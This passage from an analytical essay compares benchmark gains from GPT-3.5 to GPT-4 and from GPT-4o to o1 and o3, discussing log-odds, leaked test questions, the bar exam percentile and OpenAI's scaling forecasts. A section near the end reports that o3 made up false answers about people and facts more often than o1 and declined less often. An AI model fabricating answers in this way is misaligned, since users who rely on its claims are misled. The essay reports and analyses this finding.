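| WinoGrande | Commonsense (pronouns) | 81.6 | 87.5 | 5.9 | 0.46 | 85.1 | 0.20 |

Grade-school mathematics rose most in both percentage points and log-odds. Its log-odds gain was more than twice that of MMLU and almost five times that of WinoGrande. Coding is second in percentage points but sixth in log-odds, because its scores were near the middle of the scale. School science is second in log-odds, up from fifth in percentage points. Correcting the four multiple-choice tests for guessing adds at most about 0.1 to their log-odds gains and doesn't change the order.

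The average log-odds gain is still large without mathematics, at 0.98 over the remaining six benchmarks compared with 1.14 over all seven. A gain of 0.98 multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by about 2.7. Even the smallest gain, on WinoGrande, is slightly larger in log-odds than a rise from 50% to 60%.

The lead of mathematics is also partly due to GPT-4's training data. GSM8K has separate practice and test problems, and OpenAI included some of the practice problems in the training data. It did the same with MATH, a harder set of competition problems. OpenAI advises reading the GSM8K score as a mixture of general ability and training for that benchmark.

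The prompts may have differed too. OpenAI had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before each answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, but doesn't list it for GPT-3.5. In *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023) used this method with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version then available to developers, and measured 74.9% on GSM8K, compared with OpenAI's 57.1%. Measured from 74.9%, GPT-4's gain is 17 points, or 1.35 in log-odds, which is less than its gain in school science.

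A different baseline can also make GPT-4's gain look larger. Fu and colleagues measured 67.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, slightly below OpenAI's figure, which would raise GPT-4's gain on that test from 1.00 to 1.13. Mathematics seems to have been among the fields that gained most, but some other fields gained about as much.

Most of these gains probably share one cause. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict text, then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The academic scores are from the model before this second stage. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, the model averaged 73.7% before the second stage and 74.0% after it. The improvements in law, science, wine and mathematics therefore came mainly from the first stage, which is consistent with a common cause. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement was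 due to scale and how much to better data or methods.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, was an exception. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on it after pre-training, but much better after further training with human feedback.

The difference was smaller in everyday use than on the exams. OpenAI showed people unlabeled answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 real user prompts, and people preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears once a task is complex enough.

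### MMLU in 26 languages

OpenAI also machine-translated MMLU into 26 languages, including some with relatively little text online, such as Latvian, Welsh and Swahili. In 24 of them, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla had scored in English.

A separate Microsoft product, not GPT-4, translated the questions. Translation errors probably made some questions harder, but the software also left some names in English, which may have helped GPT-4.

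These results are good evidence that GPT-4's knowledge was not tied to English. They are weaker evidence of how much it improved on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI published no GPT-3.5 scores in the other languages, and GPT-3.5 may already have done nearly as well in Spanish or German as in English. All 26 results also come from one set of questions, so they don't extend the evidence to new fields.

Fu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54.4% and GPT-4 scored 68.7%. The log-odds gain of 0.61 is smaller than the gain on MMLU in English but still substantial.

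### GPT-3.5 was not the only rival

Using GPT-3.5 as the baseline makes GPT-4's gains look larger on some tests. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had already scored higher than GPT-3.5 on WinoGrande and DROP.

GPT-4 beat the best earlier system of any kind on six of the seven benchmarks, trailing an older specialised system only on DROP. GPT-3 had mostly trailed specialised systems. But the sizes of GPT-4's gains change a good deal in this comparison. In coding, it led by only about two problems out of 164, because other researchers had already reached 65.8% by having GPT-3.5 write tests for its own programs.

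In grade-school mathematics, a system built on Chinchilla had reached 87.3% after training on such problems and choosing among several answers. GPT-4 led it by only 0.51 in log-odds. GPT-4's largest gains over the best earlier results were in school science and HellaSwag. Its gain in knowledge was noticeably smaller, and mathematics ranked fourth.

GPT-4's rivals improved quickly. By May 2023, two months after GPT-4's launch, Google's PaLM 2 scored 78.3% on MMLU and 80.7% on GSM8K, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 scored 74.8% and 81.8%. Fu and colleagues called these the only two models comparable with GPT-4. That is generous, since GPT-4 still led PaLM 2 by 0.57 in log-odds on MMLU and by 1.01 on GSM8K. But even on its own, PaLM 2 would have made the spring of 2023 look like a time of fast progress.

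OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent months testing and adjusting it. Some of the records in the table were set after August 2022, including the MMLU record and the Chinchilla system's score on GSM8K, so GPT-4 was further ahead of known systems when it finished training than when it was released.

### Leaked questions

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions. It took three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the data. It then rescored GPT-4 without the flagged questions, and most exam results hardly changed.

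The results for individual exams mostly suggest that overlap with the training data didn't inflate GPT-4's scores. OpenAI found no overlap with the bar exam or the Leetcode problems. It flagged 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, but GPT-4 got 84% of the clean questions right and 64% of the flagged ones. The three exams with the most overlap were GRE Writing and the two AP English exams, and GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on any of them.

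In the academic benchmark HumanEval, OpenAI flagged a quarter of the problems as possibly present in the training data. Without those problems, GPT-4's score fell from 67.0% to 65.6%. OpenAI excluded BIG-Bench after finding that parts of it had accidentally been included in that data.

OpenAI acknowledges that its search for identical text misses questions with slightly different wording. The search also did not cover data from the second stage of training. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) tested programming more strictly, using problems written after the models' training data ended. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 solved any problem published after the cutoff on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles for programmers. On Codeforces, the link between whether a model solved a problem and whether the problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub changed significantly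 at the cutoff. Both findings suggest that the models had memorised some older solutions.

This is a good reason to distrust GPT-4's absolute coding scores, but less clearly a reason to distrust its gain over GPT-3.5, which had the same training cutoff and showed the same pattern. Leaked test problems could still have inflated the gain if GPT-4 was better at memorising them.

The evidence suggests that GPT-4 does about as well on new grade-school mathematics problems as on published ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, but OpenAI's models showed little or no drop. The new problems may be slightly easier, since human solvers got through a few more of them in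 15 minutes, but not by enough to hide a large drop.

So GPT-4 could solve such problems and had not just memorised the answers. The experiment can't show whether training on GSM8K's practice problems gave GPT-4 a special advantage, because such practice would also help with the new problems. Zhang and colleagues also ran their tests more than a year after GPT-4's launch.

### The bar exam percentile

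The technical report's most famous result is that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) disputes the percentile. OpenAI gave no source for it, and the bar's national organisation doesn't publish percentiles. The closest match was a chart for a February exam in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July.

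On the July chart, the same score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez estimated that it would be at the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers. Among those who passed, it would be slightly below the median overall and near the 15th percentile on the essays alone.

Martínez's correction to the headline percentile is convincing, but it has little effect on the size of the gain. By the same method, GPT-3.5 falls from the 10th percentile to about the 2nd, so the gain measured against first-time takers is 60 percentile points instead of 80. Martínez still calls the improvement impressive. After the correction, the bar exam no longer looks like a special case, because the gain on the biology olympiad semifinal was larger, from about the 32nd percentile for GPT-3.5 to the 99th for GPT-4.

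The score is also in some doubt. Half of it depends on essays. The lawyers who marked them had no official rubric or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which answers came from a model. The multiple-choice half is more reliable. Martínez ran it 50 times and averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion about the percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

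Small gains between models mean little unless the prompts were the same, as one of Martínez's side experiments shows. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with a bare prompt and 79.5% with a carefully designed one. That difference is 0.46 in log-odds, as large as GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 on WinoGrande.

### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI forecast parts of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The first forecast was of its final loss (its error in predicting text) on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The team trained small models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted the curve

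L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. The team made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and it was very accurate.

Loss says little about what a model can do, so the team also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, which small models almost never solve, and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. For each group it assumed that

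−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is how often a model solves a given problem, and α and k are positive constants fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as good. The main miss was in the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

A smooth formula like this can still produce an apparent leap. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing power halves the left-hand side, and that a small model solves each problem in a group 6% of the time. Models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power would then solve 24%, 49% and 70%. People who saw only the first and last models would see a jump from 6% to 70%, even though the developer could have predicted the whole curve.

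OpenAI's successful forecasts covered little besides coding, which was one of the benchmarks with the smallest log-odds gains. It published none for MMLU, GSM8K or the exams. OpenAI also described one task on which the trend from earlier models was misleading. Hindsight neglect asks whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of whether it made or lost money. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

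### The gap between releases

Jumps between models also look larger than they were because developers release only some of the models they train. About half of the log-odds gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on MMLU, ARC and DROP came with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained about a year before GPT-4's launch as a test run for its rebuilt training system. Most people first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed less than four months later. Anyone who had last checked benchmark scores when GPT-3 came out would have seen nearly three years of progress at once.

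OpenAI's staff saw the progress much more continuously. They had access to the smaller models, the GPT-3.5 run and, from August 2022, GPT-4 itself, seven months before the public could see its scores.

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 training runs seem to have ended only about five months apart, but the log-odds on MMLU rose nearly as much between those two models as in the almost two years between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI may have predicted the fall in loss without predicting that it would bring such large gains in so many subjects.

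## o1 and o3 (2024 to 2025): OpenAI's first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. On the same day it published scores for a stronger version, o1, which it released on December 5. It compared both with GPT-4o, its main model at the time.

Unlike GPT-3's advance, o1's did not come mostly from scale. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, using less than 20% more computing power for training. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o therefore comes close to isolating the combined effect of reasoning training and the much longer answers it produces.

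### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o

The scores in the table come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and are the percentages of questions each model got right on a single attempt. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts. MMMU and MathVista include images, and OpenAI gave no o1-preview scores for them.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Log-odds gain, GPT-4o to o1 |
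|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 | 3.34 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 2.49 |
| Physics | GPQA Diamond | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 2.17 |
| Chemistry | GPQA Diamond | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics with images | MathVista | 63.8 | none | 73.9 | 0.47 |
| College subjects with images | MMMU | 69.1 | none | 78.2 | 0.47 |
| Biology | GPQA Diamond | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 0.34 |
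| Knowledge, 57 subjects | MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 | 0.30 |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts. o1's gain on AIME was 11 times its gain on MMLU, while GPT-4's largest gain over GPT-3.5 was less than five times its smallest. Outside mathematics, o1's gains averaged 0.66 (1.20 on GPQA Diamond as a whole, 0.47 on MMMU and 0.30 on MMLU), compared with 0.98 for GPT-4. This comparison is rough because the two sets of benchmarks differ.

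The AIME baseline is slightly uncertain, because OpenAI's announcement lists GPT-4o's score as 12% in the text and 9.3% in the table. With the 12% baseline, the gain is 3.06, still the largest. The 7.6-point biology gain is too small to mean much, because GPQA Diamond has only 19 biology questions and the gain is one or two more correct answers.

The gains from o1-preview to o1 were narrower than those from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Log-odds rose by 1.28 on AIME and 1.13 on MATH but by only 0.22 on GPQA Diamond, and the MMLU score fell.

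To test programming, OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests. GPT-4o earned a rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors, o1-preview 1,258 (62%) and o1 1,673 (89%). Under the usual formula for such ratings, o1's 865-point lead over GPT-4o gives it odds of about 145 to 1 in a head-to-head contest, or 4.98 in log-odds. This figure doesn't belong in the same column as the other gains because it measures the chance of beating an opponent rather than the share of problems solved.

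OpenAI also announced that o1 was the first model to surpass PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond. The experts OpenAI recruited scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. But *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an expert score of 81.3% on these questions, slightly above o1's. In the news report, the chemist Andrew White said that chatbots' ability to help with science had generally not improved after GPT-4 until o1.

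A common objection to comparing o1 with GPT-4o is that o1 uses far more computing power per question. The blog post *o1 Turns Pro* calls the comparison "cheating, in a sense" but still counts the result as progress. OpenAI's figures suggest that extra computing power isn't enough without o1's training. When GPT-4o answered each AIME problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

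### Law, history, facts and languages

OpenAI found that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, which must include most of those in history and law. By this count, the gain was about as broad as it could be, but it was modest in size, with the average score rising by only 2.8 points. GPT-4o had already reached 88%, which left little room for improvement, and errors in the answer key may have left even less.

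Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI unhobbles o1 epitomizing the relentless pace of AI progress* estimates that o1 scored in the 98th or 99th percentile on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, up from around the 88th for GPT-4. This is a real gain in a field far from mathematics, but the LSAT mainly tests careful reading and argument, and a model can do well on it without knowing much law.

Recall of isolated facts is a better test of knowledge. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions. In OpenAI's later tests, o1 answered 47% correctly, though it could solve three quarters of the problems in a hard mathematics contest. A long chain of thought can help a model check a calculation or rule out an option, but it can't supply a date or name the model never learned.

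The results across languages add little evidence about breadth because, as with GPT-4, every translation of MMLU contains the same questions. For the *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI had professional translators translate the test into 14 languages, which removed one source of error, since it had used machine translation for GPT-4.

Performance on agent tasks also improved, but by less. On MLE-bench, where models enter machine-learning competitions, OpenAI found that the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least six points. The best, o1-preview, won at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions when it had ten attempts at each. The finished o1 scored 13 points lower.

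OpenAI's human preference test covered the kind of work that benchmarks usually miss. Trainers compared unlabeled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts in many fields. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks, including personal writing and editing text.

In a similar comparison, GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of ordinary user prompts, though the two tests used different prompts. The o1-preview result is the clearest early evidence that reasoning training could improve a model greatly in some fields and hardly at all in others. OpenAI had no commercial reason to publish it, which makes it more credible.

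### Tests that OpenAI didn't choose

The comparison site LLMBase lists scores for o1 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on the same tests. In LLMBase's *o1 vs GPT-4o (Nov '24)*, o1 is ahead on all of them. One result, a score of exactly zero for GPT-4o, looks like a failed run. The log-odds gains on the other ten are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | o1 | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
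| AIME | Mathematics | 15.0 | 72.3 | 2.69 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 97.0 | 2.33 |
| TAU-bench v2 | Using tools | 25.1 | 62.6 | 1.61 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 30.9 | 67.9 | 1.55 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 34.3 | 70.3 | 1.51 |
| GPQA | Science | 54.3 | 74.7 | 0.91 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 3.3 | 7.7 | 0.89 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 74.8 | 84.1 | 0.58 |
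| Terminal-Bench Hard | Working in a command line | 8.3 | 12.9 | 0.49 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 33.3 | 35.8 | 0.11 |

"Mathematics and coding" is too simple a description of where o1 improved. Mathematics still gained the most, but scores for following instructions and using tools rose about as much as those on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Coding gains were uneven and included both one of the larger gains in the table and the smallest.

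o1-preview's results were more modest on ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported scores of 18% for o1-preview and 5% for GPT-4o on the semi-private puzzles, a log-odds gain of 1.43. But Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 14%. o1-preview's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 0.30, and it took about ten times as long.

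The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking them against the worked examples. Extra computing power can evidently help an older model a great deal when a program can reject bad answers.

### The Princeton list

Researchers at Princeton collected published comparisons of reasoning models with earlier ones in *Reasoning Model Evaluations*. They labeled 12 of the 20 entries as improvements, six as no improvement and two as analysis. They had no "mixed" label, although it would fit some entries.

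OpenAI reported five of the 12 improvements from tests of its own models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported one from testing its own model. Of the six failures, OpenAI reported one, on writing, and another involved older models that reasoned step by step when prompted. The other six improvements and four failures come from outside tests of the o1 family.

Two of those four failures used o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. On GAIA, which tests general assistants, o1-mini scored 37%, close to GPT-4o's 35% but far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research by running its code, o1-mini scored 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.8%. These results show that o1-mini was weak at agent tasks, but they are poor evidence about o1.

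On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, o1-preview also brought no significant improvement. But in another study on the list, by the Turing Institute, it solved 64.7% of the software exploitation challenges, more than any other model tested.

The remaining failure comes from Liu and colleagues, who chose tasks on which people do worse when they reason in words. One task was to learn the rules of an artificial grammar from examples, and reasoning step by step lowered o1-preview's accuracy on it by 36.3%. Reasoning training can therefore make a model worse at some tasks, though the researchers deliberately looked for them.

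The most striking success was on planning puzzles, but it had limits. In Blocksworld, a model must find the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles, far more than earlier language models. When researchers disguised the puzzles by renaming the objects and actions, it solved 52.8%. On larger puzzles with longer solutions, it solved only 23.6%. It correctly identified just 27% of unsolvable puzzles as such, and offered a wrong plan for 54% of them.

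Goto and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-preview on a Japanese exam that combines medicine and law and certifies supervisors of X-ray work, leaving out the questions with images. GPT-4o scored between 57.5% and 70.0% on four sets of questions, while o1-preview scored between 71.1% and 86.5% and passed all four. The gain was statistically significant overall (p = 0.03) and in the section on laws and regulations, the only section GPT-4o failed. The differences in the other sections were not statistically significant.

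The Princeton researchers warn that people tend to test tasks where they expect improvement and may not report failures. A count of 12 to six is therefore not a valid estimate of the share of all tasks on which o1 was better.

### Microsoft's eight tasks

Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft ran the most systematic early comparison. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o and the December version of o1, on eight kinds of task, and usually averaged five runs. Two of the tasks were new. In 3SAT, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. In the traveling salesman problem, it must find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. Both are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

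Balachandran and colleagues reported these average scores:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 13.0 | 88.9 | 3.98 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3 | 73.3 | 3.55 |
| Calendar planning | 27.9 | 86.1 | 2.77 |
| Traveling salesman | 10.2 | 45.8 | 2.01 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 26.9 | 67.5 | 1.73 |
| Navigating mazes | 45.1 | 80.0 | 1.58 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1 | 76.7 | 1.27 |
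| Spatial relations between objects | 66.4 | 83.8 | 0.96 |

These gains average 2.23, about twice GPT-4's average over GPT-3.5, and two of the top three are outside mathematics contests. Calendar planning, an everyday office task, requires the model to find a meeting time that fits everyone's availability, time zones and priorities. GPT-4o usually met most of the conditions but missed a few, while o1 could check its proposed time and try again.

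The study is good evidence that o1's improvement extended well beyond the mathematics and code that dominate discussions of reasoning models. However, the researchers chose complex tasks that benefit from working step by step, and a program can check every answer. They did not test social reasoning, commonsense reasoning or writing.

Leaked questions can't explain much of this. The researchers generated the 3SAT and traveling salesman problems themselves. The 2025 AIME was also new, and o1 scored only seven points lower on it than on the exams from 1983 to 2024, the smallest drop of any model the researchers singled out.

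Other reasoning models did not improve on every task. DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking scored below 50% on the mazes, while Llama 3.1, a Meta model without reasoning training, scored 56.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, beat o1 on 3SAT and the traveling salesman problem but scored 62.0% on calendar planning, 24 points below o1. The breadth of o1's gains seems to have depended on more than reasoning training in general.

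Gains also shrank as problems got harder. All the models began to struggle with the traveling salesman problem beyond about ten cities, and even reasoning models got much worse at the hard 3SAT problems beyond ten variables. In science, every reasoning model scored over 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology, although the models wrote the most on chemistry. The researchers suggest that physics questions often break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on specialised knowledge. OpenAI's own scores had the same gap.

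Balachandran and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could already reach the right answers if someone picked out its best attempt. On GPQA Diamond, at least one of its five attempts was right for 74.2% of questions, close to the 77.7% that the best reasoning model averaged on one attempt. They concluded that simpler training might have produced much of the gain in science.

That conclusion is doubtful, because someone who guessed at random five times on a four-option question would hit the right answer 76% of the time. 3SAT is a fairer test because a model can't easily solve it by guessing. On 3SAT, at least one of GPT-4o's five attempts was right for only 35.1% of the problems, while o1 solved 88.9% with a single attempt.

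### How much pre-training was o1 worth?

Epoch AI has tried to put the gains on one scale with a measure called the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which OpenAI would have needed to increase GPT-4o's pre-training compute to match o1's score without reasoning training.

To calculate it, Epoch AI plots each GPT-series model's benchmark score against the computing power used to train it and fits an S-shaped curve. It then finds the computing power at which the curve reaches o1's score and divides that by the computing power actually used to train GPT-4o.

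In a simple version of such a curve, each tenfold increase in computing power raises the log-odds by a fixed amount b. A log-odds gain of g then corresponds to

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/b).

If g is 1.2, roughly o1's gain on GPQA Diamond, and the slope b is 1.25, the result is about 9. The result would be 16 if b were 1.0 and 6 if b were 1.5, so a small error in b changes it a lot.

Epoch AI's estimate for o1 on GPQA Diamond is also about 9. On two mathematics tests, the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME, Epoch AI found gains on the order of ten for early reasoning models. The same method gave estimates from 1 to 100, centered on about 10, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. With its largest reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

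Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, for several reasons:

- Few models have both a known score and a known amount of computing power, and leaked questions may have inflated some scores.
- OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 grew out of. The Claude estimate depends on a similar guess.
- The result depends on how much a model writes before answering. For Claude, reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally.
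- Training methods improved over the GPT series, but the curve credits all the progress to computing power. That makes the curve too steep and the estimate for reasoning training too low.

The estimated tenfold gain for less than 20% more training would still be enormous if the true gain were only threefold or fourfold. But the estimate covers only particular tests, and the ones with enough data are in mathematics and science.

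Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models across its collection of benchmarks. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five points higher on most of the others. The benchmarks with almost no improvement included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, and a test of creative fiction.

One explanation, from an Epoch AI essay, is that reinforcement learning needs many attempts with feedback on each, so it works best on tasks where answers are easy to check, unlike writing a short story. One exception to the pattern is AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on it, even though GPT-4.5 is a larger model known for its writing.

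### o3 in December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024, 15 days after releasing o1. Its most publicised result was on ARC-AGI, where it scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives o1's best score as 32%. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called o3's result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

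The result was a leap for a language model, but three details make it less clear-cut than it first appeared. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. Achieving the higher score cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. A large combination of cheap specialised programs could already score 81% on a different private set of puzzles.

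OpenAI reported that its o3 preview scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, when most rivals scored around 2%. The difference between 2% and 25.2% is a log-odds gain of 2.80. CometAPI's *OpenAI Unveils o3 and o4-mini* also lists scores for the preview of 96.7% on AIME 2024, 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only on the day o3 was announced. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned 300 of the questions and had the solutions to all but 50. This access makes the score harder to trust than one from a test the developer couldn't see, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the solutions.

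### The version people could use

OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. The released model could work with images, unlike the preview, and used less computing power per question. OpenAI had also adapted it for chat. The table compares the two models. The released model's coding and science scores come from Beebom's *OpenAI releases o3 o4 mini reasoning AI model*.

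| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | Log-odds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7 | 53 | −1.02 |
| FrontierMath | 25.2 | about 10 | −1.11 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7 | 83.3 | −0.36 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7 | 69.1 | −0.12 |

The ARC-AGI figure, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), is for the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. At medium, the released o3 led o1 by 0.87 in log-odds, less than half the preview's lead of 1.89. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, were below 3%.

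The FrontierMath discrepancy drew more criticism because OpenAI had advertised the higher figure. Epoch AI published its own, lower result two days after the release, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The two tests used different versions of the benchmark, one with 180 problems and the other with 290, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from aggressive use of computing power. So the announcement wasn't false, but customers never received the system it described.

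Even an accurate FrontierMath score is hard to interpret. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that some of the problems were unexpectedly easy for AI. People who can't see the questions therefore can't tell whether a higher score means that a model has become much better at original mathematics or just that it has solved more of the easy problems.

The preview and release versions of o3 differed most on the two tests for which OpenAI had used unusually large amounts of computing power. The release version kept most of the preview's performance on ordinary science questions and software bugs. The newsletter The Pulse reported that the release version's Codeforces rating was 2,706, more than 1,000 points above OpenAI's first figure for o1.

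o3 was a large improvement on OpenAI's previous model but a small one on the frontier as a whole. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, so o3 led it by only 0.24 in log-odds. The Pulse describes o3's lead over Gemini across several benchmarks as marginal.

### More answers, more of them wrong

Factual reliability got worse with o3. PersonQA is a set of questions on publicly known facts about people, and OpenAI measured how often models answered correctly and how often they hallucinated, or made up a false answer. The first two columns are for PersonQA and the last two are for SimpleQA.

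| Model | Correct, PersonQA | Fabricated, PersonQA | Correct, SimpleQA | Fabricated, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong. The PersonQA figures fit this. o1's rates of right and wrong answers add up to 63%, so it presumably declined to answer, or gave no clear answer to, the other 37%. For o3 that remainder is only 8%. Compared with o1, o3's share of right answers rose by 12 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 17. Accuracy on the questions each model attempted fell from about 75% for o1 to 64% for o3.

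So o3 may have had slightly more factual knowledge than o1, but it was much less likely to decline to answer when it lacked the knowledge. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would record this as progress. On SimpleQA, even the number of correct answers barely changed. o4-mini, a smaller model released the same day as o3, did worse than o1 on all four measures. OpenAI attributes this partly to small models having less knowledge of the world.

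Scores on OpenAI's tests of refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules were similar to o1's. Many of those scores were already close to the maximum, so we can learn little from them about how broad the gains were.

### Did o3 widen the pattern?

OpenAI made o3 largely by scaling up the methods it used for o1. OpenAI says it used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning and let the model reason for longer. The strongest results were again in mathematics, coding and science, while recall of facts hardly improved.

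o3's main addition was the ability to use tools and images while reasoning. It could search the web, run Python code, or crop and rotate a photo. This probably helped with longer jobs. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, longer than it had expected from earlier trends, though METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

There is some evidence of gains in work that is harder to check. OpenAI reports that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks, and that o3 did especially well in programming, business consulting and generating creative ideas. OpenAI gave no separate figures for these fields, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from programming.

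o3 mostly repeated o1's pattern of benchmark gains at a higher level, and tools and images widened it somewhat. It is harder to tell how much of either model's advance came from reasoning training, because OpenAI has never published a full comparison of one base model with and without that training.

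## DeepSeek-R1 (2025): one base model with and without reasoning training

DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores on 20 benchmarks for both R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model from December 2024. This is close to a comparison that OpenAI never published, of one base model with and without reasoning training.

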